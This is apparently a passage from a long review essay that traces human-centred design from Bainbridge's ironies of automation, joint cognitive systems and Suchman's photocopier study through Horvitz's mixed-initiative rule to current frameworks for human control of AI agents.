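Some recent writers argue about language models much as Hutchins argued about classical AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue against thinking of large models primarily as intelligent agents. They compare the models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have accumulated. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Their co-author Shalizi (2025) calls the models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

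In the Knight First Amendment Institute's 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi use the phrase "category error" for the idea that large models are self-motivated agents in the making. They think people are mistaking a summary of human culture for a mind, much as Hutchins thought researchers had mistaken a model of people and their tools for a model of the mind. Farrell and Shalizi build on Simon's work, so the resemblance to Hutchins looks like a parallel rather than a sign of his influence, and it is an odd one given Shalizi's review of Hutchins's book.

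The comparison helps explain where the models' abilities come from, but it is weaker as an argument about what the models are. People get long multiplication from their culture too, and it doesn't follow that they aren't thinking when they use it. Farrell and colleagues also treated AI agents as a mostly hypothetical future development, but coding agents are now in common use, and a system can be both a cultural technology and an agent.

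### What a designer needs

Designers don't have to settle any of this. They need a unit of analysis that reveals problems a smaller one would miss, and under Rupert's position they can choose a large one without any theory of minds. Someone redesigning a coding agent's approval requests could follow a command from the agent to the screen, the programmer and then the files, and note what information gets lost on the way. They should also ask what the programmer is trying to do, as an activity theorist would. The findings would be the same whether or not the programmer and the agent together count as a thinker.

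The claim that a system of people and tools really thinks needs much stronger evidence, such as a representation that belongs to the group and to no single member. This claim can also do harm in a design document. "The system knows the command is dangerous" might mean that the programmer has understood the risk, or only that an unopened log file contains a warning, and a designer has to find out which.

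## How did these ideas reach automation and early AI?

Engineers who worked on power stations, factories and cockpits began to analyse people and machines together at about the same time as the San Diego group, and at first largely independently of it. One reason was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which drew worldwide attention to operators' mistakes. Another came from aviation, where automation reduced accidents overall, but analysts increasingly traced pilots' errors to faulty use of complicated automated systems (Gersh, McKneely and Remington, 2005).

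### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, argued that a designer who thinks human operators are unreliable will try to automate as much of their work as possible. The operators are left with the tasks the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which may not add up to a sensible job. Licklider had noticed these leftover jobs in 1960. Bainbridge added that automation weakens the skills operators need to do them.

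Suppose a chemical plant has to move to a higher temperature. An experienced operator makes a few adjustments and the temperature settles smoothly at the new level. A novice overshoots, corrects too far and sets the temperature swinging. After years of watching an automatic controller, an experienced operator may have become a novice again. Operators usually have to take over when something has gone wrong, and the job then needs more skill than usual.

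Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who must suddenly take over from a computer gets no such preparation. Bainbridge also worried that the automated plants of the time relied on operators who had learned by running them manually, which the next generation would never have done.

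Watching the automation is hard, though it may seem easier than taking over from it. Experiments on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

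Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for an operator to monitor a computer that makes decisions faster than a person can and takes more into account. The operator can't check each decision in time and can only judge whether it looks acceptable. But if the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough, it's unclear whether to accept the computer's decision or the operator's when they differ.

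She suggested several remedies:

- Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator.
- Automatic systems should fail obviously. A controller that keeps opening a valve to make up for a leak, for example, will hide the leak until the valve can open no further.
- If operators have to check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods they can follow, at a speed they can follow, even if this is less efficient.
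- Where shutting down is simple and cheap, the system should do it automatically. This is no use for an aircraft in flight.

None of these solutions is complete. Unforeseen faults can't be simulated, so training has to teach general strategies. The most reliable systems may also need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice with real faults.

*Ironies of Automation* is a five-page review, and some of its claims have more support than others. Bainbridge cited experiments on vigilance and on the difference between experienced and inexperienced operators, but no study that followed operators as their skills faded. The evidence on computer assistance was mixed. In one pair of experiments, people performed better without an autopilot when they had only one thing to control, but better with one in a complex cockpit simulator. These results support using automation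 to help busy people, but not removing most of their work.

Bainbridge cites neither Norman nor Hutchins, so her work developed in parallel with theirs. The San Diego group came to automation separately a few years later. In *The "Problem" of Automation*, Norman (1989) thanks Hutchins for his guidance and argues that the problem is poor feedback and interaction, not automation itself. This agrees with Bainbridge's point about hidden failures. But better feedback only helps people notice trouble, and they may still have forgotten how to deal with it.

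### Joint cognitive systems

Also in 1983, Erik Hollnagel and David Woods proposed a field called cognitive systems engineering. In *Cognitive systems engineering* (1999), a reprint of that proposal, they contrasted the field with older research on people and machines, which had dealt mainly with the physical side of work. *Engineering Cognitive Systems* (2017) explains that the name could mean either doing systems engineering from a cognitive point of view or engineering systems that are themselves cognitive. Hollnagel and Woods meant the second, and they were referring to a joint cognitive system, which is a person and a machine analysed as one unit that does a task together.

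Two years later, Woods's *Cognitive Technologies* applied this idea to expert systems, then the leading commercial form of AI. An expert system applies specialists' knowledge, often written as rules, to a narrow task. Mycin, a well-known example, diagnosed infections and recommended drugs. According to *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986), such programs often contained no statement of the limits of their knowledge.

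In the typical "computer consultant" Woods described, the user starts a session, enters data when prompted, and accepts or rejects the machine's solution. Woods argued that this makes the user an interface between the machine and the world, someone who fetches data and filters out bad answers, even if the designers think they have built an interface between the user and the machine. He cited one proposal to let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them, so that the doctors would be more willing to accept its conclusions.

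This leaves the user in a double bind, responsible for the outcome while the machine controls how the problem gets solved. Some users may reject everything the machine recommends, while others may never dare to override it. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues argue in *Behind Human Error* (1994) that hindsight makes the bind worse, because people can get the blame for rejecting good advice, for following bad advice, or for rightly rejecting bad advice and then failing to solve the problem themselves.

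Woods also pointed out how little anyone knew about people's ability to spot a machine's wrong answers. He modelled the person and the machine as two decision-makers in series, and found that the pair could do worse than the machine alone. The pair's performance depends heavily on how readily the machine raises an alarm.

For example, suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks and 100 of them involve a real fault. On a cautious setting, it catches 80 faults and gives 100 false alarms, so 44% of its alarms are real. On an eager setting, it catches 97 faults but gives 990 false alarms, so only 9% are real. The monitor distinguishes faults from normal operation equally well on both settings, and the eager setting is better if only missed faults count. But a busy operator who learns that ten in eleven alarms are false will probably stop investigating them.

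Users who reject a program's answer still have work to do. Woods quoted an engineer's complaint that programs for laying out integrated circuits shut the designer out of the process, then leave five wires unconnected for the designer to fix. The designer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, and has to rethink the whole problem. Programmers may have the same difficulty when they repair code that an AI agent has nearly finished.

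Woods looked at studies of advisers who helped computer users at a university to find out what good advice looks like. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser asked for specific facts, thought them over and announced a solution. The solution usually worked, but often for a slightly different problem from the user's. In the better sessions, the adviser and user shared control and identified the problem together. Woods therefore wanted machines that would criticise a user's plan, warn of side effects and answer questions such as "what would happen if?"

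He also recommended direct manipulation, citing Hutchins, Hollan and Norman's paper. He cited the San Diego volume on user-centred design as well. These citations document a link between the San Diego work and the design of AI systems by the mid-1980s.

### Technicians and an expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians using an expert system to find faults. The machine ran the diagnosis as a series of questions, and the technicians supplied the data. Technicians who wanted to reason about the fault themselves had to do so without the machine's help.

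Woods and colleagues summarise the results as showing that this arrangement was very brittle when there were complications. A situation might be new to the machine or have special conditions, a technician might follow an instruction incorrectly, or the expert system might have a bug. Somebody then had to notice that the diagnosis had gone wrong and correct it. This was hard for a technician who only fed the machine data, because it required an independent understanding of the fault.

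The experiment supports Woods's 1985 prediction, though he helped to run it, and the later summary gives no success rates. It also tested an arrangement that he disliked, and the poor results of that arrangement do not show that a machine which criticised the technician's own plan would work well.

Other studies suggest that the problem also occurs without computers. Woods and colleagues describe an experiment in which people assembled an electrical circuit. They made more errors with only a list of steps than when they also had an explanation of how the steps related to the circuit's structure and function. During real and simulated accidents, some nuclear plant operators using paper instructions kept following a procedure that no longer fitted the situation, while others saw that it didn't fit but adapted it badly.

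Management can make this harder. After Three Mile Island, one nuclear plant required its workers to follow every written procedure exactly. But the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other, so workers could get into trouble for departing from a procedure or for obeying a bad one. They secretly adopted a way of working that one of them described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Managers who looked only at the rules would have thought the plant was more tightly controlled than it was.

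*Real-Time Expert System Interfaces, Cognitive Processes, and Task Performance* reports an experiment that supported directing operators' attention to where they needed it most. But this had a side effect: operators did worse on less critical cases that still mattered than when they could choose where to look. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, later reduced the requirements for cooperation to two. People must be able to see what an automated system is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily.

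### Billings and human-centred aviation

At NASA, Billings (1991) proposed guidelines in *Human-centered aircraft automation* for making automation as useful as possible to pilots without compromising their authority. "Human-centred" already referred to control as well as ease of use nearly thirty years before "human-centred AI" became a label.

Billings argued that because pilots are responsible for a safe flight, they must have the authority to bring it about, and so must remain in command. His other principles follow from this one. To command a flight, pilots must be involved in it, and to be involved, they need enough information. They must also be able to monitor the automation, so it has to behave predictably. Since pilots make mistakes too, the automation should also monitor them. Pilots should be able to tell what the automation is set to do, and the automation should have information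 about what the pilots intend.

An off switch alone would satisfy the principle about command but not the ones about information and monitoring. A pilot who can switch off the autopilot at any time is formally in command, but a pilot who doesn't know which altitude the autopilot is heading for has no good way to decide when to use the switch.

In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, the safety writer Sidney Dekker recalls Billings applying the same argument to air traffic control. Billings objected that people will ultimately hold the controller responsible, and that nobody can fairly be responsible for something over which they lack full authority. This is a good argument about fairness, but it doesn't prove that giving people authority makes a system safer. Bainbridge had pointed out that some failures happen within seconds and need an automatic response. In those cases people can exercise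 command only in advance, by deciding what the automation will do.

Billings's ideas spread partly through Ohio State University, which he joined after retiring from NASA. Woods also worked there, and Woods and colleagues cite Billings's premise about responsibility. Nuclear researchers borrowed his framework too. *Development of a framework of human-centered automation for the nuclear industry* warns that a technology-centred design process could introduce entirely new kinds of human error, as had already happened in cockpits. In a later book, Billings attributed the main problems of aviation automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Coupling means that a small change in one part of a system can affect other parts.

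### Skill and power at work

Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present at night, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. She took this as a sign of how much skill matters to people. Skill lets them take over with confidence and is part of their status. Some engineers and trade unionists in Britain and Scandinavia made skill the central issue, and used "human-centred" to describe technology that preserved workers' skill and gave them more say.

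These ideas had a predecessor in socio-technical theory, which treats people, technology and organisation as a single system. *Theorizing Technology* (2010) describes the theory's aim as the "joint optimisation" of the technical and social sides of an organisation. For example, a faster machine could reduce a factory's output if installing it broke up a team whose members used to help each other, and an engineer who measured only the machine would miss the cause.

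Mike Cooley, a design engineer and trade unionist at Lucas Aerospace, brought the argument to computers. In the 1970s he and his colleagues responded to threatened job losses with their own plan for making socially useful products, but management rejected the plan. Cooley warned in his book *Architect or Bee?* that computers could turn skilled designers into machine-minders. Howard Rosenbrock, a control engineer in Manchester, worked on manufacturing systems that kept decisions with skilled machinists. They could write and correct a machine tool's program on the shop floor, instead of loading metal for a program written in an office. Karamjit Gill carried these ideas into debates on AI through the journal *AI & Society*, founded in 1987.

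Expert systems were an obvious target for critics, since their builders set out to put specialists' knowledge into a program. In a 1991 argument included in *For Work / Against Work*, a database of writing about work, Perrolle said that this "expert replacement model" did to professionals what Taylorism had done to factory workers. Taylorism is a management style that breaks a job into simple steps and takes decisions away from the people who carry them out. In Perrolle's account, a company extracts knowledge from its experts, then hires less experienced people to operate the program in jobs that don't let them become experts. Bainbridge had predicted the same result from the psychology of memory and practice.

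Computer scientists in Scandinavia worked directly with trade unions from the early 1970s. In the UTOPIA project of the 1980s, computer scientists and print workers used simple mock-ups to design tools for newspaper production. This approach became known as participatory design, in which the people who will use a system share in decisions about it. User-centred design doesn't require users to share in decisions. Gould's team listened carefully to athletes, but the designers decided what the Olympic Message System would do and whether to build it. Halverson lists participatory design and user-centred design as separate methods.

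Giving users more power over a design doesn't always make it better. A system that preserves a machinist's skill may cost more, and a nurse's preferences may conflict with a patient's interests. User participation doesn't settle whose interests should come first, but it makes the conflict harder to ignore. It also raises the question of whether anyone wanted the job redesigned, which Norman's gulfs leave out and which matters even when a screen is very easy to use.

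### Suchman's photocopier

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox PARC, had a different objection to the AI of the 1980s. Her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* describes people using an unfamiliar photocopier with a computerised help system. The system's designers had written a plan for each kind of copying job, which the machine used to infer what users were doing and choose its next instruction.

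Suchman filmed people working in pairs, so that they would naturally discuss what they were doing. She then transcribed each session in columns, separating the user actions that the machine could detect from those it couldn't. The machine could detect a button press or a change in the copier's state, but not a puzzled conversation, a pointing finger or an attempt to start again.

This explains why instructions could make things worse. If someone opens a cover just to see what is underneath, and the plan calls for an open cover at that point, the machine may move on to the next instruction. The user takes this as confirmation and continues in the wrong direction. At other times, people who had done nothing wrong took the machine's response to mean they had made a mistake. A human helper could have noticed the confusion and corrected it.

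Suchman concluded that people use plans as resources when they act, and that plans don't determine each step. Her book shows why designers can't assess a plan without asking what the machine will be able to detect when the plan goes wrong. A machine that can detect little has what Hutchins would call a narrow horizon of observation. The book doesn't show that plans are useless, and Vera and Simon could reasonably reply that a system with better information might revise its plan.

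The book influenced work on joint cognitive systems, and Woods and colleagues cite it when they argue that more detailed instructions can't remove all ambiguity. Language models have since overcome some of the copier's limits, because users can explain their goals in ordinary words. But users still have to think to explain them, and an agent that receives only typed text can't see a user's facial expressions, such as a frown.

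### Direct control or software agents?

By the late 1990s, some researchers wanted software that would act without waiting for instructions. *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation* (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997) announced a debate on the idea at that year's main conference on human-computer interaction. Pattie Maes of MIT favoured software agents that would learn a person's habits and interests and take over some of the work, while Ben Shneiderman favoured direct manipulation, which leaves each action to the user.

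Maes based her case for agents on the amount of work users faced. Someone with 200 emails a day may not want to sort each one by hand, however good the controls are. Shneiderman wanted interfaces that people could understand, predict and control, with users remaining responsible for what they did. If an agent files an important email in the wrong place, its user may never know there was a mistake to correct.

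The two positions are less opposed than the debate's title makes them sound. An agent can sort the emails, show what it has moved, and let the user easily undo each move. But this works only if the user looks, and checking all 200 emails would cancel most of the benefit. Shneiderman returned to the problem two decades later with a framework that aims for both high automation and high human control.

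### When to act, ask or do nothing

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz proposed combining automation with direct manipulation. In a mixed-initiative system, either the person or the computer can take the next step. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, illustrated his principles with LookOut, which worked with the company's email and calendar software. LookOut used the message on the screen to help people add appointments to their calendars (Jude, 2020, *Principles of Mixed-initiative User Interfaces*).

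The principles include automating only where it adds real value, accounting for uncertainty about what the user wants, and continuing to learn from what the user does. The timing of help also matters, so LookOut used a message's length to estimate how long someone would need to read it before they would welcome an offer.

Horvitz's rule for deciding what to do comes from decision theory. The system estimates the probability *p* that the user has a particular goal, such as arranging a meeting. Each option also has two utilities, numbers that express how good the result would be if the user has the goal and if the user doesn't. Lecture slides from UBC give the formula for acting:

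Expected utility of acting = *p* × (utility of acting if the user has the goal) + (1 − *p*) × (utility of acting if the user doesn't)

The system does the same sum for doing nothing and for asking, and chooses the option with the highest result. With invented utilities from 0 to 100, the choice might look like this:

| Option | User wants a meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Act: open the calendar and fill in the details | 100 | 50 |
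| Ask: "Shall I schedule this?" | 90 | 80 |
| Do nothing | 30 | 100 |

If the system estimates a 10% chance that the user wants a meeting, acting scores 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 50 = 55. Asking scores 81 and doing nothing scores 93, so it should do nothing. At 50%, acting scores 75, asking 85 and doing nothing 65, so it should ask. At 90%, acting scores 95, asking 89 and doing nothing 37, so it should act.

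The choice changes at two thresholds. Doing nothing and asking score the same when 100 − 70*p* = 80 + 10*p*, so *p* = 25%. Asking and acting score the same when 80 + 10*p* = 50 + 50*p*, so *p* = 75%. If the system couldn't ask, it would have a single threshold at about 42%, and would act on many weak guesses that it would otherwise ask about.

The thresholds also depend on how much harm a mistake would do. An unwanted calendar window is a small nuisance, but suppose the system sends invitations to forty people and can't take them back, so that acting wrongly scores −500. The system should then ask unless it is more than about 98% sure. This is a precise version of a sensible policy for AI agents, which is to require more certainty before an irreversible action.

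Mutlu's 2026 course slides still call Horvitz's work "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems". But the rule depends on accurate probabilities and well-chosen utilities. An overconfident system will act when it should ask. Somebody also has to choose the utilities, and a company that profits when people use its automation may assign a small penalty to unwanted help. Cooley and the Scandinavian designers would have wanted users to help set these values.

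Asking often creates a different problem. Asking is valuable because the user gives a considered answer, but after many questions a tired user may answer carelessly, even if each question was reasonable on its own. Suppose this makes asking worth 30 points less, whether or not the user wants a meeting. With the original utilities for the other two options, asking is then never the best choice, and the system should act whenever *p* is above 42%.

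## What do current human-centred AI frameworks ask for?

Horvitz's rule covers individual decisions about whether to act, ask or do nothing. Frameworks now labelled "human-centred AI" are broader, and their main requirement is that people should keep control while machines do more of the work. The best-known is by Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland, who argued for direct manipulation in the 1997 debate over software agents.

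### From one scale to two axes

Engineers had long ranked automation on a single scale. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, studying remotely operated undersea machines, described one with ten levels. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if a person approves, at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to object, and at level 7 it acts and then reports what it did. At level 10 it decides everything and ignores the person. A coding agent that waits for approval of each command is at level 5, and one that runs the commands and then lists them is at level 7.

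Higher levels leave the person less say, so the scale encourages designers to assume that more automation must mean less control. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, rejects this assumption, though he admits repeating it in his own textbook. In the 1986 edition he wrote of balancing automation and human control. Shneiderman (2021) pointed out in a talk that by the 2016 edition he was writing of ensuring control while increasing automation.

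His framework puts human control on one axis and computer automation on the other, which gives four combinations:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| **High human control** | Bicycles, pianos | Lifts, phone cameras |
| **Low human control** | Clocks, mousetraps, landmines | Airbags, pacemakers |

Shneiderman wants high human control and high automation together for complex, poorly understood tasks, but not for every task. People play the piano partly for the pleasure of mastering it, and an airbag has to inflate before anyone could decide anything. A phone camera combines control and automation. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaky hands, while the user previews the picture and chooses when to take it. If the camera focuses on a bush instead of the person behind it, the user can tap the person on the screen to refocus.

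His most detailed example is a device that gives pain relief to hospital patients:

| Design | What the patient does | What the device does |
|---|---|---|
| Low control, low automation | Nothing | Gives a fixed dose regularly |
| Low control, high automation | Nothing | Chooses doses using the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors |
| High control, low automation | Squeezes a trigger for more | Blocks new doses for 6–10 minutes and limits the total over 1–4 hours |
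| High control, high automation | Squeezes a trigger for more | Chooses a suitable dose from data about the patient and disease, prevents overdoses and explains the limits |

The second design fails because sensors can't measure how much pain a patient feels. The fourth uses the information that the patient and the device are each best placed to provide, and adds a control centre where hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps. But Shneiderman defines control loosely. He counts both the third and fourth designs as high control, even though the patient largely determines the dose in the third and the device does in the fourth. He acknowledges that researchers still need objective measures for the two axes.

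He also thinks a design can have too much automation or too much human control. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that could push the nose down relied on a single sensor. The designers believed the software couldn't fail, so Boeing left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it. Too much human control can also kill people, which is why many aircraft block reverse thrust until the landing gear registers the plane's weight on the ground.

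Shneiderman draws on user-centred design mainly through direct manipulation, for which he cites his own 1983 paper. His design rules repeat its main features and add progress indicators and completion reports. In *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, he describes his methods as observing users, running usability studies and following people at work for weeks. In the 2020 paper, he cites Bainbridge and Horvitz and thanks David Woods for comments, but he does not cite Norman or Hutchins. His slogan "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" resembles distributed cognition, but the resemblance does not show that he drew on it.

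### When the system is faster than the person

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of research on people working with AI, still describes the axes as independent. This seems right when the person and the machine control different things, as with the camera, but is wrong when the person is supposed to check the machine's actions.

If an agent takes ten actions a minute and a person needs 20 seconds to understand each one, the person can check three of the ten. If the agent speeds up to 100 actions a minute, the person can check only 3%. Checking every action would mean slowing the agent to three a minute and losing most of the benefit of automation, so the old trade-off between human control and automation does apply to this kind of control.

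Shneiderman says there is no time for human control of airbags, so he relies on careful design, extensive testing and monitoring in use. This is reasonable for a device that does one thing, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that nobody can list all the action sequences an agent might produce. They also say that agents generate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them. Agents now do the complex, poorly understood work for which Shneiderman wanted high human control, but at speeds where he thought human control was impossible.

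People can still exercise control by setting limits or approving a plan before the agent starts, or by undoing its mistakes afterwards. Shneiderman notes that high-speed trading programs have lost billions of dollars within minutes, but that market managers can often repair the damage if they have good records of the trades. Nobody can take back a leaked password, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off switches and rollbacks may not work for agents, especially when their actions are irreversible. It adds that effective oversight can be expensive enough to undermine the reason for using an agent at all. The axes are therefore independent only as far as people can choose good limits in advance or reverse what goes wrong.

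Definitions are also a problem. *Human-Centred Learning Analytics and AI in Education* (2023) rates automation partly by how many stages of a task the computer handles, from gathering information to deciding and acting. If high automation includes making the decision, it already takes some control from the person. The review also closely links human control to a sense of agency, which may be misleading too, because a programmer who approves every command can feel in charge without understanding any of them.

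### Teams, companies and outside reviewers

Shneiderman doesn't expect a good interface to do everything. In a 2021 article for Communications of the ACM, he gives 15 recommendations in three layers:

- **Development teams** should keep records like an aircraft's flight recorder, test for errors and bias, and build interfaces that help people understand the system's decisions.
- **Organisations** should build a safety culture. Leaders should commit to safety in public, hire and train people for it, and have review boards examine failures and near misses.
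- **Outside bodies** should review the results. He includes regulators, auditors, insurers, campaign groups and professional societies.

For a coding agent, the team might log every command, the company might investigate cases where the agent almost deleted something important, and an outside auditor might repeat Anthropic's experiment with planted dangerous commands. None of this appears on the approval screen, so these layers of oversight extend the unit of analysis well beyond it.

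Shneiderman reports several objections to his proposals. Software teams may not be able to afford these practices, companies under pressure may lose interest in safety, and industry insiders may push professional societies towards weak standards. He suggests annual safety reports with standard measures and independent oversight, but auditors have no agreed way to measure human control. Outside pressure has had some success, though. According to Shneiderman, the Algorithmic Justice League, a campaign group, got large companies to reduce gender and racial bias in their facial recognition products within two years.

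### Xu and the personal-computer boom

In *Transitioning to human interaction with AI systems*, Xu, Dainoff and colleagues (2021) begin their case for human-centred AI by comparing AI development with early personal computing. As more people bought personal computers in the 1980s, the problems caused by neglecting ordinary users became obvious, and the field of human-computer interaction developed to address them. They write that "history seems to be repeating", and think AI developers are making the same mistake by concentrating on algorithms, with more serious consequences.

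Xu and Dainoff (2021), in *Enabling human-centered AI*, say that many interaction specialists still join AI projects as they did forty years ago, only after someone else has set the requirements. By then it may be too late to ask whether people need the system.

The analogy works less well for the people an AI system harms. Someone who couldn't use an early word processor could buy a different one. One of Xu's examples of AI harm is an innocent person arrested because of a facial recognition error. That person neither chose nor used the system. Testing the software with police officers might make it much easier to use and still leave out the person it could harm most.

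Xu's January 2026 account goes well beyond user testing. It sets out nine principles, including augmentation, human control, accountability and sustainability, and applies them at four levels: the individual, the organisation, the wider ecosystem of AI systems and society. It also includes a five-stage scale for companies, from unsystematic efforts by individuals to continuous improvement. At the fourth stage, a company has to track measurable indicators such as usability and fairness audit results.

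At the individual level, Xu treats a person and an AI system as a joint cognitive system, a term that Hollnagel and Woods used. He applies Mica Endsley's theory of situation awareness to both partners, so that each perceives the situation, understands it and predicts what will happen next. In his framework, the AI can be a collaborator as well as a tool, but the person keeps final authority. Shneiderman rejects the idea of computers as teammates, and Xu concedes that critics have valid concerns about losing human control.

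Xu cites Norman's 1986 work for human-centred design, and he and his colleagues say that human-centred AI is rooted in it. The link to distributed cognition is weaker. Xu takes his model of the two partners from Endsley and traces his organisational levels to socio-technical theory. The focus on two thinking partners also differs from Hutchins's approach. In his account, cockpit memory depends heavily on speed bugs, which have no awareness and aren't partners.

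### Microsoft's guidelines and what came after

Microsoft's guidelines are more specific. For *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (2019), Amershi, Weld and colleagues started with 168 possible recommendations from industry, research papers and public articles. Three team members sorted them into 35 concepts, then removed those that were too vague (such as "build trust"), too narrow or not specific to AI, which left 20 guidelines.

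Eleven team members each spent an hour looking for examples and violations of the guidelines in AI products, covering 13 products or features in total. The team cut the list to 18 guidelines. Then 49 design practitioners tried these on 20 popular products and judged whether each guideline was relevant and clear. The team reworded some guidelines and asked experts to check the changes.

The guidelines cover four periods in the use of an AI system. When people first use the system, it should make clear what it can do and how often it may be wrong. During use, it should time its actions to suit the situation. When it makes a mistake, people should be able to dismiss it, correct it and find out why it happened. Over time, the system should learn from its user, but change cautiously. One music service followed the guideline on accuracy by introducing its recommendations with "we think you'll like".

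These tests showed that practitioners could understand the guidelines and find uses for them, but not whether products that follow the guidelines lead to better decisions or fewer accidents. The method also favoured what products already did. The first list included guidelines on telling users when to take control and on handing over to a person where appropriate. The team found few examples of either, so it merged both into a guideline on doing less when the system is unsure what the user wants. If few products in 2019 handed control back to people, designers may have needed that advice more.

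Amershi and colleagues drew on user-centred design. They cite Norman's advice to build in safeguards such as verification steps, and they adapted heuristic evaluation, a standard usability method in which reviewers check a product against a list of rules. Eight of their 18 guidelines also match principles from Horvitz, one of the co-authors. The guidelines show little sign of distributed cognition, since nearly all concern one user and one product.

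Microsoft still offers the 18 guidelines, with design patterns for applying them, in its *HAX Design Library*. Zhu, Wang and colleagues published the most direct update for agents, Carnegie Mellon University's *Design Principles for Human-Agent Interaction*, in 2026. They argue that the 2019 guidelines suit limited tasks such as search and recommendations, but don't fully cover agents that share control with people for a long time and remember earlier sessions. They reviewed 106 papers published since 2019 and produced 14 principles for the same four periods.

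Some of the principles are new. Agents should remember what users value as well as what they did, avoid making users unhealthily dependent, and share the work of recovering from misunderstandings. Control should shift with the risk and the stage of the task, and users should be able to override the agent at any point. Zhu and colleagues put consistency ahead of accuracy because people can learn to allow for predictable errors. This makes sense if an assistant always misfiles the same kind of email, but less so if it predictably deletes something. Another principle is to give priority to preventing serious errors.

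These principles can conflict. Zhu and colleagues want agents to avoid interruptions that aren't urgent, but an approval request is an interruption, and somebody has to decide which commands are urgent enough to justify one. The evidence also comes largely from other settings, as the application areas they list include negotiation, education, health and games, but not programming. They applied the principles to nine existing agents and found limitations in those agents, which shows that the list can help reviewers find faults, but not that correcting those faults makes people better at supervising agents.

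Zhu and colleagues draw on human-computer interaction for the idea of judging technology by human needs, and cite both Horvitz and the Microsoft guidelines. But they dropped a candidate principle about evaluating the design process because it didn't concern the agent's behaviour. A company could therefore satisfy all 14 principles without involving users in the way Gould and Lewis recommended.

### Fischer's use of distributed cognition

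Gerhard Fischer of the University of Colorado is unusual in explicitly basing his approach on distributed cognition. In *A Research Framework Focused on AI and Humans* (2022), he cites Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh and calls their theory a "fundamental framework" for combining human minds with suitable technology. He contrasts "AI and Humans", in which tools and other people extend what someone can do, with "AI versus Humans", in which machines replace people.

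Fischer distinguishes between adaptive and adaptable systems. An adaptive system changes itself to suit its user, which takes the user little effort but leaves them with less control. Users change an adaptable system themselves, so they stay in control but have to learn how it works. Programmers who write their own rules about which commands a coding agent may run are using it as an adaptable system. Fischer hopes designers can combine the two.

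Fischer warns that people may rely too much on their tools and lose skills, as people who use satellite navigation may lose their knowledge of local geography. Powerful tools can also be hard to learn, and people may get drawn into decisions they don't care about. He expects trade-offs that designers have to work out for each situation.

Fischer's version of distributed cognition differs from Hutchins's. He describes it as adding external memory to biological memory, which is close to the "memory aid" view of speed bugs that Hutchins rejected. He also treats it as an alternative to automation, and asks which tasks should go to people with tools and which to AI systems acting independently. For Hutchins, automated and manual cockpits are equally distributed systems. His theory can help explain how either works, but it doesn't address how much automation is desirable. Fischer's preference on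 that question comes from his own concern with quality of life.

### "Human-centred" in policy

In policy, "human-centred" has more to do with rights than with usability. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019 that included "human-centred values and fairness". The purposes of the European Union's AI Act, set out in Article 1, include promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires human oversight for high-risk systems.

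Neither text cites Norman or Hutchins, and what they mean by "human-centred" doesn't depend on either writer's work. Protecting people's rights doesn't guarantee that a system is usable, or vice versa. For example, a benefits system could respect everyone's legal rights and still have a form that hardly anyone can complete. The purpose clause aims both to protect people and to promote the uptake of AI, and these aims can conflict because strict protections may slow uptake.

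### Which humans?

The main criticism of human-centred AI is that the label covers incompatible aims. Datamation quotes Amershi as saying that human-centredness means ensuring that what Microsoft builds, and how it builds it, "begins and ends with people in mind". Almost any company would probably say the same about its own work.

Recent literature reviews support the criticism. Xu describes one by Capel and Brereton (2023), who analysed more than 250 studies and found four main themes: explaining AI decisions, designing and evaluating systems with people, teamwork between people and AI, and ethics. The teamwork theme conflicts with the framework of Shneiderman, one of the best-known advocates of human-centred AI, who opposes treating computers as teammates. Another review, by Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou (2025), lists both augmentation and automation among the field's purposes. Desolda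 and colleagues (2025) require designers to involve users and aim to improve people's performance and satisfaction.

A product could pass some of these tests and fail others. According to *On some Foundational Aspects of Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Xu asks for behaviour that people find intuitive, while Shneiderman asks for more human control. An agent that quietly does what its user seems to want may be very intuitive but give the user few chances to control it.

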